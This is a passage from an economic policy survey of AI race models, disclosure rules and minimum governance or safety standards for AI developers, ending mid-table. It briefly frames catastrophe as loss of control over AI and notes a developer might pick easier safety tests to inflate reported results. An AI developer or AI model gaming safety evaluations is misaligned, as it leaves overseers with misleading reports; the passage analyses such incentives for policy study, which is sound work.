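The irrelevance result holds only with many similar firms, none large enough to move the price. Goshen and Levit list unequal firms and market power among the conditions that make governance matter again. A handful of AI developers bidding for the same researchers would hardly meet the requirements for irrelevance. Even so, a regulator would still need to show that a floor moves the market in the right direction.

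### Investors, entrants and scattered owners

A firm that needs outside money may adopt strict governance even if no law requires it. Acharya and Volpin add an entrant that must raise capital to their model and, for simplicity, give managers no power to set their own terms. Suppose monitoring costs are the same at both firms (K = 2) and entry costs 2.6. Investors will fund the entrant only if its output minus pay covers the entry cost, so it can spend at most 0.4 on pay. To keep pay that low, it monitors at 0.64. The incumbent, no longer facing generous counter-offers, monitors at 0.50. If the entrant had not needed capital, both firms could have monitored at 0.35.

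Acharya and Volpin favor this mechanism because it doesn't require a regulator to know each firm's costs. They suggest making firms return spare cash to shareholders, so that they need investors' money to expand. But investors impose discipline only when the project barely covers its capital. If entry cost 2 instead of 2.6, investors would tolerate pay of up to 1, and their demands wouldn't affect governance. Investors who expect enormous profits from AI may also put little pressure on firms' governance.

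An incumbent can also use weak governance to keep rivals out. Suppose entry costs 2.8, so the entrant can spend only 0.2 on pay, and a second manager would add 1 to the incumbent's output. If the incumbent publicly commits to monitoring just below 0.33, it must pay managers about 0.67 each. The entrant can't compete with those offers even if it catches every misbehaving manager. The incumbent then hires both managers and, despite the higher pay, earns 2.56, compared with 2.25 if it lets the entrant in.

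A floor just above 0.33 would let the entrant in. Output would rise from 4 to 6 because each manager would work where she produces 3. The extra monitoring would cost about 1. Acharya and Volpin see a strong case for regulation here if the gain in output is large enough.

Their comparison leaves out the entrant's capital, however. If the 2.8 buys real resources, such as computing power, total surplus falls by 1.8. Other numbers would also produce a loss. An incumbent in the model blocks entry only if a second manager is worth more to it than her pay. An entrant that it can block produces only a fraction π of that pay after covering its capital, so moving the manager there always reduces total surplus. The case for entry would have to rest on something outside the model, such as lower prices for customers.

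Ownership matters because monitoring often falls to one large shareholder, who bears its cost but receives only part of the savings in pay. The incentive to monitor is proportional to the shareholder's stake. In the earlier example with two identical firms, monitoring was 0.30 and expected pay was 0.93. If a shareholder with 20 percent of each firm did the monitoring, monitoring would fall to 0.06 and expected pay would rise to 1.15.

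Founders could prevent this by selling a large stake to a single investor, who would want compensation for tying up so much money. Competition for managers makes such a sale less worthwhile because part of the benefit of closer monitoring goes to rivals, so scattered ownership at one firm encourages it at others. For one assumed cost of holding a large stake (A = 0.5 in Acharya and Volpin's formula), founders would sell a 50 percent stake if managers had no outside offers or bargaining power, but only 26 percent in the worked example.

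Activist funds can buy large stakes later and tighten governance, which also lowers pay at firms they don't invest in. They will do so only if they keep enough of the gain and can either monitor at lower cost than existing owners or better afford to tie up money. Acharya and Volpin point out that fierce competition to buy firms would give most of the gain to the sellers, leaving the funds little reason to buy.

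### Whether to exempt small firms

Legislators often exempt small firms because compliance costs those firms proportionately more. The unequal-firms example partly supports this, since a floor of 0.4 greatly harms Birch. But an exemption can remove the whole benefit of the law. If the floor applied only to Alder, Alder's cost would rise from 0.851 to 0.854 and Birch's wouldn't change. Neither firm's owners would gain, because Alder's saving when the floor covered both firms came entirely from stricter governance at Birch.

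In this example, a regulator minimizing combined cost would leave Alder at 0.345, the level it already chooses, and raise Birch from 0.167 to about 0.22. This is nearly the opposite of a small-firm exemption. A lower minimum for small firms would do better than either a full exemption or a common standard, and Alder could compensate Birch out of its own gains. Dicks's ranking supports the same conclusion, because in it the smallest firms impose costs on all the larger ones.

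The result is different for small firms that depend on outside investors. The entrant in the capital example already monitors more than the incumbent, so exempting it from a moderate floor would change nothing. An exemption causes trouble when the small firm has enough money of its own and competes for the same managers, and a firm's size alone doesn't show which kind it is.

Lax formal governance may also suit a small firm. In a response in the *Yale Law Journal*, Lund presents evidence for two explanations of why governance differs between small and large companies. Small companies may have good reasons to differ, or index funds may be pressing large companies into uniform arrangements that create no value. Either explanation weakens the case for raising every small company to the large companies' standard.

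These arguments concern what owners pay managers. An AI regulator might care more about accidents, in which case an exemption should depend on how dangerous a company's products are. A ten-person developer with a dangerous model could do the public great harm without affecting anyone else's pay.

### Why managers charge for scrutiny

Better disclosure, which looks like a gentler alternative to a floor, can aggravate agency problems and raise executive pay, according to *Information Disclosure and Corporate Governance* (Hermalin and Weisbach, 2012). In a working version of the paper, Hermalin and Weisbach (2008) model owners who hire a chief executive whose ability nobody yet knows, including the chief executive. The owners later see a performance report and use it to decide whether to dismiss him, or to expand or shrink the firm.

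The owners' new estimate of the chief executive's ability is a weighted average of what they expected at the start and what the report shows. The report gets half the weight if it is as precise as their original estimate, and three quarters if it is three times as precise. A more precise report therefore moves the estimate further, up or down. Owners like this because they can act on what they learn. But the chief executive's job and future pay now depend more on an uncertain result, so he will accept the post only for more money.

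In one of their examples, owners use the report to adjust the firm's size, and the chief executive dislikes a cut more than he likes an equal expansion. The table uses their formula with invented values for that dislike (β = 0.75) and for the owners' initial uncertainty (τ = 1).

| Precision of the report | Owners' gain from better decisions | Chief executive's pay | Gain less pay |
|---|---|---|---|
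| No information | 0 | 0.75 | −0.75 |
| 1.35 times that of the original estimate | 0.29 | 1.00 | −0.71 |
| Perfect | 0.50 | 1.24 | −0.74 |

Owners do best with a fairly good report, and a law that required a perfect one would cost them money.

Acharya and Volpin reach the opposite conclusion about pay because the managers in their model earn a premium for behaving well, which scrutiny lets owners reduce. In Hermalin and Weisbach's model, the chief executive earns only enough to make the job worth taking, so owners must compensate him for any new risk. Requiring a minimum level of scrutiny should therefore cut pay where managers earn a comfortable premium and raise it where they would otherwise leave. A researcher with several offers from outside the regulated industry is in the second group.

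Hermalin and Weisbach (2011) also find that larger firms tend to choose stricter disclosure, other things being equal, so a common minimum would bind mainly on smaller firms. In their model, where managers sort across firms by ability, a rule that binds on only some firms could raise every executive's pay, whereas Dicks's minimum governance standard would lower pay. Evidence from American pay-disclosure rules leans towards an increase. Choi, Cicero and Mobbs (2019) found higher pay after one such rule, and Gipper found a similar association, concentrated partly at smaller firms. However, these rules may have worked by showing executives what they could earn elsewhere.

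Shareholders may support disclosure laws that they would have been better off without. Once a chief executive has accepted a salary, more disclosure seems to give shareholders information at no extra cost, so they have a reason to lobby for it. Future chief executives will expect this and ask for higher pay. Hermalin and Weisbach note that shareholders would like to commit in advance not to lobby. Although a governance law can hold founders to a promise to investors, changing the law in this case would break an understanding with managers.

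### How disclosure changes behaviour

A chief executive whose future depends on a report has a reason to make it look better. In Hermalin and Weisbach's model, he can inflate the report, for example through aggressive accounting, but this takes effort he would rather avoid. Owners expect the inflation and subtract it, so they are not misled. He still has to inflate the report, because owners would subtract the expected amount even if he hadn't added it. Under a standard assumption about attitudes to risk, he puts more effort into this when reports are more precise, because owners then give them more weight.

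A manager does more damage if he improves the firm's report by harming the firm. For example, he might win orders this year with secret rebates that cost the firm more next year. Precise reporting makes this more tempting. An AI developer that had to publish how many safety tests it passed might similarly choose easier tests, and it would have more reason to do so if the report were more prominent.

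Penalties help only if they are severe enough. A mild penalty doesn't stop the chief executive from distorting the report, and owners must compensate him for the risk of punishment as well as for the effort. In one numerical example, this compensation is 0.33 with no penalty, 0.47 when the penalty is half the level that would stop distortion, and zero at that level. The penalty must reach nearly nine tenths of that level before the compensation falls below 0.33. The executive bears these penalties personally, unlike a fine that the company pays.

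What a firm discloses matters as well as how much. If outsiders can see which project the chief executive chose, he prefers risky projects, because a bad result from an obvious gamble reveals little about his ability. If they see only the result, he prefers safe ones. Hermalin and Weisbach show that either arrangement can be better for owners, depending on which projects are available. Publishing AI development plans therefore may not make executives cautious, because a failed gamble may harm their reputations less when everyone knew the odds, even if it harms the public just as much.

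### Why firms publish too little

*Forcing Firms to Talk* (Admati and Pfleiderer, 2000) studies firms whose reports also help investors value other firms. For instance, investors can more easily price a company about to sell shares if similar companies already publish detailed accounts. In *Corporate Disclosure*, Stanford Graduate School of Business' summary of the research, Pfleiderer explains why firms lack an incentive to provide this benefit: "I don't get paid for the benefit I'm creating for someone else".

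Suppose a detailed report costs Alder or Birch 3 to prepare and lowers each firm's cost of raising money by 2. Neither publishes, because the publisher would lose 1, although the two firms together would gain 1. A rule requiring both to publish would help if their reports covered different matters, since each firm would then save 4. But if the reports largely overlapped and together saved each firm only 2.5, the rule would leave each firm 0.5 worse off than if neither published.

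A uniform requirement can fail because the right amount of disclosure depends on its cost and on how closely the firms' fortunes are related, and a small change in either can call for a very different amount. Admati and Pfleiderer find that voluntary disclosure is often inefficient, but that a minimum standard of precision only sometimes improves welfare. Subsidies have the same limits. In the overlapping case, a subsidy of 1.1 for any firm that publishes would produce the best outcome, exactly one report, but neither subsidies nor standards are always better.

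The threat of regulation may be enough to make firms disclose information voluntarily. Suijs and Wielhouwer (2019), in *Disclosure policy choices under regulatory threat*, find that firms mostly disclose just enough to deter regulation. Often this works only if some firms disclose more than others, and each firm would prefer that the others do so. Self-regulation can then fail even though every firm wants to avoid regulation.

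### When disclosure could replace a floor

Disclosure is the natural remedy when the problem is missing information. If one developer, Alder, discovers that a common safety test fails to detect dangerous behaviour, its rival Birch could use that finding at once, but Alder has little reason to write it up carefully for a rival's benefit. Requiring developers to report such failures would correct this spillover directly, whereas requiring a minimum number of auditors would not. The case for disclosure is weaker when rivals could use the information to build more capable models. Hermalin and Weisbach leave out this drawback, which matters more when developers in a race hide their capabilities.

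Disclosure may also be enough when a founder wants to keep a promise to investors, because it lets them see whether the founder has loosened the company's controls. This works only while the company still needs their money and they can tell controls that are enforced from those that exist only on paper. If either condition fails, a legal minimum standard for controls is more effective.

Disclosure is a poor substitute for regulation in correcting the governance externality. Even if Birch publishes every detail of its weak monitoring, Alder still has to match its offers. Publication also gives Birch's shareholders no new reason to correct the weakness, unless they were unaware of it.

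Harm to outsiders is the hardest kind for disclosure to reduce, because the people who read company reports are often not the people at risk. Disclosure can still help if customers leave, staff refuse to work on a project, or a regulator acts on what it learns. If the readers are investors who want faster development, a candid report of weak safety controls might change nothing.

Securities law isn't designed to fill this gap either. American rules require companies to report many matters only if they are material, meaning important enough to the company's investors. Georgiev (2019) observes that this threshold rises with the size of the firm, so the largest companies can lawfully leave out matters that are large in absolute terms. A $50 million lawsuit over an AI accident could be the most important fact about Cedar and too small for a technology giant to have to report, even though the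 people harmed would be just as badly off. A disclosure rule meant to protect them would have to base its threshold on the harm, not the company's revenue.

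## Models of AI developers racing each other

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, presented an early mathematical model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the most capability after subtracting its safety level wins. The winner's safety level is then the probability that everyone avoids disaster, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains. A team has a reason to reduce safety only if it minds losing to another team. More teams and more enmity between them can therefore increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. *Racing to the Precipice* also finds, surprisingly, that information can increase the danger, because a team that knows a rival is close has a clearer reason to reduce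 safety.

### How danger builds up

Gan models the race over time, covering a "takeoff period" that begins when an AI system can automate machine learning engineering and ends when an AI system surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and serving customers. At full speed, a lab uses 50 percent for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for customers, and the takeoff period lasts 18 months.

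A lab must cut its research sharply to slow down much. Its compute doubles every six months regardless of its pace, so a slower lab has more compute when it reaches each later stage. Research also has diminishing returns, with four times the compute only doubling the pace. Halving the share of compute it devotes to research, from 50 to 25 percent, lengthens the takeoff period only from 18 to 22.1 months.

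Hazard is the monthly rate at which a catastrophe occurs if none has happened yet. Gan has in mind mainly a loss of control over AI. Part of the hazard comes from having a powerful model in use, and it accrues every month. The rest comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows, and it accrues with each gain in capability. Adding up the hazard over the whole period gives the cumulative hazard, H, which determines the probability of catastrophe:

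P = 1 − e^(−H)

A hazard of 1 percent a month adds up to a cumulative hazard of 0.12 over a year, or a probability of about 11 percent. Gan assumes a probability of 75 percent at full speed, which means a cumulative hazard of 1.39. Three quarters of that hazard falls in the second half of the capability scale, which a lab at full speed passes through in about three months.

Safety research builds knowledge that lowers both kinds of hazard at every later stage. A year of research at the 5 percent share cuts all later hazard to 36 percent of what it would have been.

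### What a month of delay is worth

A lab that slows down spends more time exposed to dangerous models, but it also knows more about safety when it reaches each stage. Gan combines these effects in the "value of a month":

V(x) = H′(x)/τ(x)

x is the share of compute that goes to capability research, H′(x) is the cumulative hazard added by a small increase in that share, and τ(x) is the number of months the increase saves. V is therefore the hazard that labs avoid if they all take one month longer. When x is 50 percent, the knowledge gained in an extra month lowers cumulative hazard by about 0.108, and the extra exposure raises it by about 0.026. V is therefore roughly 0.083, which lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 73 percent.

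If the labs learned nothing from safety research, V would be negative at every speed in Gan's calibration, and even a speed rule would not slow anyone down. The case for going slower depends on the labs using the time to learn, because delay would otherwise only prolong the danger.

### Why the labs hurry

A lab has two private reasons to arrive sooner. It values earlier profits more, which Gan represents with a discount rate of 0.25 percent a month. Arriving sooner also improves its chance of winning commercial leadership. A one-year lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 2.5, so a lab that is a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals wins 55 percent of the time instead of a third. With three labs, the improved odds are worth 2.5 percent a month, for a total private gain of 2.75 percent a month.

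A lab that delays alone gives up this whole gain but removes only a third of the hazard that a joint delay would remove, because the other two carry on. It therefore slows down only if the value of a month is at least three times 2.75 percent, or about 8.3 percent. For N labs, Gan writes the condition at which a racing lab stops speeding up as:

V(x) = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

In this formula, r is the discount rate, κ measures how much a head start improves the odds, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. With three labs, discounting accounts for 0.25 percentage points of the 8.3 percent, the hazard externality for 0.50 and the contest for 7.5.

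A speed rule set in the labs' joint interest would reflect all of their hazard but not the prize, because one of them will win it at any common speed. Such a rule slows every lab until another month is worth only 0.25 percent. The table compares racing with this rule and with two hypothetical cases that each remove one force.

| Case | Research share, % | Takeoff period, months | Catastrophe probability, % |
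|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50 | 18 | 75 |
| Racing without the hazard externality | 3.1 | 37 | 33 |
| Racing without the contest | 0.33 | 55 | 12 |
| Common speed rule | 0.06 | 69 | 6 |

The share of the danger attributed to the contest depends on whether the contest or the hazard externality is removed first. Removing the contest first cuts the probability of catastrophe by 63 percentage points, or 91 percent of the difference between racing and the speed rule. Removing it second cuts the probability by only 27 points, or 39 percent of the difference. The order matters because the two forces multiply. A lab that counts only a third of the hazard acts as if every private gain, including the gain from winning, were three times as large. Gan's figure of 65 percent is the average of the two orders. When the assumed probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent, the contest explains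 69 percent of the difference if removed first and 20 percent if removed second.

Gan's calibration assumes that racing labs spend half their compute on capability research, then makes the contest strong enough to produce that result. Under these assumptions, discounting and shared hazard alone can't explain such a fast race. But Gan doesn't measure how badly labs want to win, so the calibration isn't independent evidence that the contest is strong.

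None of the three forces is an agency problem, because the labs' owners want the speed they get. A board that monitored managers perfectly would therefore not slow the labs down.

### More labs, open findings and one lab's restraint

In Gan's model, each lab races harder as more labs join, assuming that the industry's hazard at a given common speed doesn't depend on the number of labs. Under this assumption, two labs would spend 11 percent of their compute on capability research and face a 53 percent probability of catastrophe. Four or five would spend 95 percent, the most the model allows, and face 81 percent. If each lab instead adds a fixed hazard of its own, labs may slow down as others join, but total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

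In the main version of Gan's model, a governance floor so expensive that it drove one of three labs out of business would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 53 percent, even if the required audits achieved nothing. This is a poor reason to make audits expensive, because the model leaves out prices and customers, who might lose from having only two suppliers. It also holds each remaining lab's compute fixed, although in practice a remaining lab might buy the failed lab's machines.

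Open publication would also slow the race. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead of the others. Each lab's research would also advance the whole industry, so the lab would weigh the full hazard it added against its own gain from arriving sooner. Labs would then choose the same pace as under the speed rule. In practice, however, labs publish late and withhold some findings, and foreign rivals can read what they publish. Publishing safety findings or the share of compute spent on safety would not slow the race, since rivals could still get ahead on capability.

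One lab slowing down alone lowers the risk of catastrophe much less than a common rule would. If one lab slows to the pace the speed rule would set, its two rivals reduce their research only from 50 to 35 percent. The probability of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, a drop 27 percent as large as the one a common rule would bring. When the prize is small relative to what labs keep without winning, rivals even respond to slight restraint by speeding up. In this model, the three labs would not keep a voluntary pledge either, because each would gain by breaking it.

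### Audits that leave speed free

Gan applies the model to the White House accord, which covers audits but not speed. Each lab would still gain as much as before from arriving sooner, so the accord would not slow the race. Gan acknowledges that audits could make the race safer by increasing safety research, and tests this possibility by imposing larger safety shares on every lab in the model.

A mandatory safety share of 25 percent, five times the baseline, lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75.0 to 53.6 percent. Adding a common speed rule lowers it to 4.1 percent. Gan takes this difference as a sign of how little audits can do on their own, but the probabilities understate the effect of the safety share because, when catastrophe is very likely, even a large cut in hazard leaves the probability high. Converting each probability to cumulative hazard with H = −ln(1 − P) gives a fairer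 comparison.

| Policy | Catastrophe probability, % | Cumulative hazard | Hazard removed, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing, 5% safety share | 75.0 | 1.39 | – |
| Racing, 10% safety share | 67.5 | 1.12 | 19 |
| One lab slows to the speed rule's pace | 57 | 0.84 | 39 |
| Racing, 25% safety share | 53.6 | 0.77 | 45 |
| Speed rule with at most 12 months' delay | 47 | 0.63 | 54 |
| Speed rule | 5.8 | 0.06 | 96 |
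| Speed rule and 25% safety share | 4.1 | 0.04 | 97 |

The mandatory safety share removes about 45 percent of the hazard without limiting anyone's speed. The full speed rule removes far more, but it nearly stops capability research and stretches the takeoff period to almost six years. If governments tolerated only a year's delay, the speed rule would beat the safety share by less than seven percentage points.

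Labs offset part of the reduction in risk by racing faster. Under the 25 percent safety share, they raise capability research from 50 to 75 percent of compute. Had they stayed at 50 percent, Gan's formulas would put the probability of catastrophe at about 46 percent instead of 53.6 percent. If audits made safety research more productive, labs would offset between 26 and 34 percent of the reduction in risk by racing faster.

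Controls that simply made development less dangerous would work less well. Suppose audits caught enough mistakes to remove a fifth of the hazard at every speed. A month of delay would then be worth a fifth less, and Gan's equations imply that labs would increase research to the 95 percent limit. The probability of catastrophe would fall only from 75 to 74 percent. Controls that halved the hazard would lower the probability to 57 percent, because labs at the limit can't speed up further. Labs speed up less in response to better safety research because faster learning makes each month of delay more valuable, which partly offsets the effect of the reduced danger.

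These offsets are probably too large. Labs that use 75 percent of their compute for research and 25 percent for safety have none left to serve customers, but Gan leaves customer revenue out of the labs' payoff. A company that needs revenue to pay for its chips would have to stop sooner.

A mandatory safety share is also much stronger than a duty to have auditors. An audit team can report that a lab spends 5 percent of its compute on safety without any power to raise that share. The 45 percent is therefore an estimate of what a floor might achieve if it changed how labs used their compute, not a forecast for the accord. Such a floor would reduce accidental harm, including harm to outsiders, but leave the competition between labs unchanged. Gan's model has no market for managers, so the governance externality does not affect these results.

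### Where the calibration fails

Gan takes several of the main numbers, including the 75 percent probability and the 18 months, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. These numbers are judgments, and for some plausible alternative values, the model can't reproduce the assumed race.

It fails when the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months. A shorter period concentrates the same danger in fewer months, so speeding up avoids more exposure. With a nine-month takeoff, the value of a month rises until labs spend 16 percent of their compute on research and then falls. A lab whose rivals spent 50 percent would do better by spending almost nothing on research or going to the limit, so 50 percent can't be the outcome, however much a head start is worth. Forecasts that Gan cites have medians of 9 to 18 months, so part of that range is below the 13-month threshold.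 Labs in a nine-month takeoff still race at the limit when the contest is kept at its baseline strength, so the failure doesn't imply that a short takeoff would be slow or safe.

If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8 percent, discounting and the hazard externality are enough to push labs past 50 percent research without the contest. Surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites report median estimates of 5 to 10 percent. Gan argues that the model's figure should be higher because the model assumes that a full-speed takeoff happens. A reader who still accepts the surveys' figures has little reason to accept Gan's finding that the contest is the main cause.

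The calibration also fails if more than about 79 percent of the hazard comes from the use of powerful AI models rather than from training new ones. Finally, each lab in the model picks one research share and keeps it. Real developers watch each other and adjust, which could change whether a pledge holds.

### When losing is worse than racing

In Gan's model, each added lab brings its own compute. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead divides a fixed pool of resources among firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at or above human level. Each firm splits its resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom. In this model, more of the pool goes to speed when more firms share it, so fragmentation is dangerous even if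 the industry's total resources don't grow.

They also find a critical market size beyond which firms keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. An example with invented numbers shows how this can be rational. Suppose four firms are racing, the winner earns 100 if all goes well, and there is a 20 percent chance of a disaster that costs every firm 1,000. The winner's expected value is 80 − 200 = −120. A firm that drops out while the others continue still expects to lose 200. Staying in gives it a one-in-four chance of winning, which reduces its expected loss to 180. As Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), a catastrophe affects firms whether or not they are in the market, so they may as well take part and hope to win.

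*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds a similar "suicide region" using a different model, in which firms choose when to invest under uncertainty. It proposes liability as the remedy, even for catastrophes that would leave nobody to sue. The paper argues that survivable and fatal accidents stem from the same failures of control, so a developer that can't tell in advance which kind it would cause has reason to prevent both. This only partly solves the problem of companies that can't pay for the harm they cause, because the law must still make survivable accidents expensive enough to deter developers.

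In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, more resources for each firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on the risk of doom reverses at the critical size. With few competitors, extra resources can make development safer because firms use some of them for safety. If complying with a governance floor used up resources that would otherwise go to both speed and safety, it could therefore increase the risk in a concentrated industry and reduce it in a crowded one. A floor that required firms to spend more on safety would avoid this problem because it would directly change how they divide resources between speed and safety.

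A minimum governance standard could also slow the race by making firms' promises of caution credible. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, as UChicago Harris summarises it, rivals should slow down when one firm convincingly commits to moving more cautiously. A board committee with a legally protected power to delay development might make such a commitment convincing, but an audit team that reported to owners who wanted speed would not. The benefit also depends on how rivals respond, and they respond less helpfully in Gan's model.

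### Releasing too early or too late

Competition does not always make firms reckless. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study two firms that each decide whether to release an AI system immediately or test it first. Early release reveals whether a system is safe, and a firm withdraws an unsafe system after one period, which ends the harm. A firm that tests first may still miss a fault, and a rival that released early keeps more than half of the market.

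Suppose each system has a 55 percent chance of being unsafe. A firm with the market to itself earns 1 per period from a safe system and pays 1 in liability for an unsafe one. Immediate release then loses 0.10 on average (0.45 − 0.55). If testing is perfect and both periods count equally, the firms together do best by waiting, but a firm may release early to gain an advantage over its rival. The table uses a moderate correlation between the two systems' safety (ρ = 0.5).

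| Market share an early firm keeps, % | Expected gain from being early | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.03 | Both wait |
| 70 | 0.07 | Both wait, or both release early |
| 90 | 0.13 | Both release early |

The middle row shows what Choi and colleagues call a race driven by fear of missing out. A firm that releases alone bears the whole expected loss of 0.10, which exceeds the gain from being early. When both release, each has half the market and half the loss, so releasing becomes worthwhile. Both firms would still be better off if they had waited. A race is more likely when the systems are more similar, because both systems are more often safe at the same time and the firms must then compete later.

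The opposite failure occurs when testing is poor and a firm can learn from its rival's experience. Suppose the two firms' systems are either both safe or both unsafe, with a 60 percent chance of being unsafe. Tests catch three quarters of unsafe systems, and a firm that releases early keeps 60 percent of the market. If only one firm releases early, it earns 0.04 and its rival earns 0.16. If neither does, each earns 0.07. Both therefore wait, although one early release would raise their combined profit from 0.14 to 0.20.

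Whether waiting harms society depends on how bad a failure would be. Choi and colleagues find that if the two periods count equally and the harm is large enough, society does best when neither firm releases early. The value of learning from an early release also depends on being able to withdraw the system before it does more damage. A regulator worried about irreversible catastrophes therefore has little reason to correct this kind of delay, but one concerned with ordinary product defects might have reason to.

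Liability needs careful design for the same reason. Firms ignore some of the harm they cause, but they also ignore the benefits customers receive. If D is the total harm from an unsafe system, C is the customers' benefit from a safe one and the firm's profit is 1, the liability that aligns a single firm with society is:

L = D/(1 + C)

When customers gain as much as the firm does, the firm should pay for half the harm, because full liability would make it too cautious. With two firms, half liability aligns their joint interest with society's, but it doesn't stop either one from releasing early to beat the other.

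Better internal testing would not necessarily stop them either. The firms in the first example have perfect tests, but if being early gives them a large enough advantage, they release without waiting for the results. A governance floor that only required a testing team would not solve this problem. A floor that barred release until the team had finished would remove the advantage of skipping the test, and would in effect regulate the speed of releases. Choi and colleagues would prefer to reduce the advantage of being early, for example through public support for open models, but they accept that direct regulation based on risk may be necessary.

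### When developers can watch each other

Gan's finding that pledges fail depends partly on the assumption that labs choose their speed only once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms watch each other and can change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances steadily, and a disaster is possible only while the more advanced firm's capabilities are ahead of safety knowledge. The firms can race at full speed or "pace", meaning advance only as fast as safety knowledge does.

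A firm's profit grows with its own capability at rate α and shrinks with its rival's at rate β. Safety advances at a fraction g of full speed. In the simplest version, any firm ahead of safety creates the same constant hazard, λ, for both. There are then three cases:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms can't sustain pacing.
- If λ lies between that level and (1 − g)α, both pacing and racing are stable outcomes.
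- If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable, but racing whatever happens is not.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1. Between them, each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a rival that never slows down makes racing the better choice for the leader, but the leader would earn only 1.5 percent less by slowing down briefly.

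This model gives another reason to distinguish controls that reduce danger from controls that speed up learning. Suppose λ is 0.6 and the firms are pacing safely. If better controls cut λ to 0.45, pacing would no longer be stable, and the firms would race and face a danger they had avoided. If a governance floor instead sped up safety research enough to raise g from 0.5 to 0.6, the lower limit on λ for stable pacing would fall to 0.4, and the firms could keep pacing even with λ at 0.45. An audit that catches mistakes is still valuable when firms are racing anyway, but it can weaken the fear that keeps other firms from racing.

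Hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain. Developers use new models internally before releasing them, so a firm can race in secret and build a lead that grows until its rival notices. Under Fudenberg and Koh's formula, with the same values and a discount rate of 3, pacing survives detection delays of up to 0.35 time units when λ is 0.8, but only 0.09 when λ is 0.6. When λ is above the upper limit, pacing survives any delay, because neither firm wants to run the risk even if it can do so secretly.

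Here a governance floor could address the product-market externality if it revealed internal progress to rivals. Fudenberg and Koh suggest outside evaluators who work within a company, such as those from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. An evaluator who told only the company's board would not help, because rivals still couldn't respond. Gan notes that the White House accord doesn't require companies to publish audit results.

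Armstrong and colleagues find instead that information increases danger. Their teams choose safety once, so they can't punish or reward what a rival does next, and knowing that the rival is close encourages them to gamble. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, secrecy is the greater danger because firms can respond to each other. Real developers can respond too, but learning that they are behind may still push them to develop less safely, as it did participants in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. The safest disclosure would probably show whether a company is keeping to an agreed pace without revealing exactly how far ahead it is.

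### Speed rules and governance floors

A limit on development speed affects the race more directly than minimum standards for internal governance, but it is harder to enforce. If every lab slows equally, none loses its place, but a lab that secretly speeds up improves its chance of winning. A regulator would need to know how each lab uses its compute, including on unreleased models. Internal auditors could measure this, and whistleblower protection could help expose false reports. Governance standards can therefore make a speed limit workable, even if they wouldn't slow any lab by themselves.

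The rules also carry different risks for competition. Companies that agree to slow research may find it easier to agree on prices as well. Gan argues for treating safety standards and limits on research differently from agreements on prices or output, but does not claim that exempting them from competition law would be harmless. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who fear that intervention would mainly protect established firms. A governance floor can also protect those firms if its costs drive out smaller competitors, though it doesn't require rivals to coordinate their pace.

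Some rules combine features of both. Suppose the law required Alder and its competitor Birch to finish specified safety tests before releasing a model and let their safety committees block release until then. Alder's six-week delay would no longer leave the market open to Birch, because Birch would have to complete the same tests. This would address the early releases that Choi and colleagues describe. It would do much less to slow the race in Gan's model, because both companies could keep training stronger models during the tests. To slow that race, the rule would also have to cover development inside the company.

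## Models of minimum safety levels for AI suppliers and their customers

AI often reaches its users through two companies, one that builds a general model and another that adapts it for a particular job and sells the result. For example, Harvey and Thomson Reuters train OpenAI's models further on their own legal data to make assistants for lawyers (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2026, *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*). A government that wants safer products can set a minimum safety level for the builder, the adapter, or both. The EU AI Act places some duties directly on builders, including a duty on providers of general models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office (LawAI, *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*).

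Economic models of this choice set a minimum level of product safety, whereas a governance floor sets minimum requirements for audits, safety teams and similar arrangements. The two would have the same effect only if the required arrangements made the product safer. If a law made Alder hire auditors and Alder paid for them by cutting its safety tests, the product might be no safer than before. The models also assume that a regulator can measure safety and punish any shortfall severely. In practice, a regulator can check whether a company has an audit team far more easily than it can check how safe the company's product is. This makes governance rules easier to enforce, but complying with them doesn't guarantee a safer product.

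### How a weak minimum can lower safety

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model a builder and an adapter that share the revenue from a product. In the simplest version, buyers pay only for safety. The builder first brings the product to some level of safety, and the adapter can then add more. Each firm's cost is a cost parameter times the square of the safety it adds, so each additional unit of safety costs more than the last.

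Suppose Alder builds the model and a smaller company, Elm, adapts it. The product earns 2 per unit of safety, the firms split this equally, and both cost parameters are 1. Their payoffs are:

Alder's payoff = final safety − (safety Alder adds)²

Elm's payoff = final safety − (safety Elm adds)²

Without regulation, each firm adds 0.5 units of safety, because further safety would cost it more than the 1 per unit it receives. Final safety is 1.0, and each firm earns 1.0 − 0.25 = 0.75.

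Now suppose a law requires Elm to sell a product with safety of at least 0.9. Without the law, the product's safety is 1.0. But if Alder now adds nothing, Elm must supply the whole 0.9 or leave the market. Elm stays, because it would earn 0.9 and spend 0.81. Alder does add nothing, because it loses only 0.1 in revenue and saves 0.25 in costs. Final safety therefore falls from 1.0 to 0.9.

| Rule | Safety Alder adds | Final safety | Alder's payoff | Elm's payoff |
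|---|---|---|---|---|
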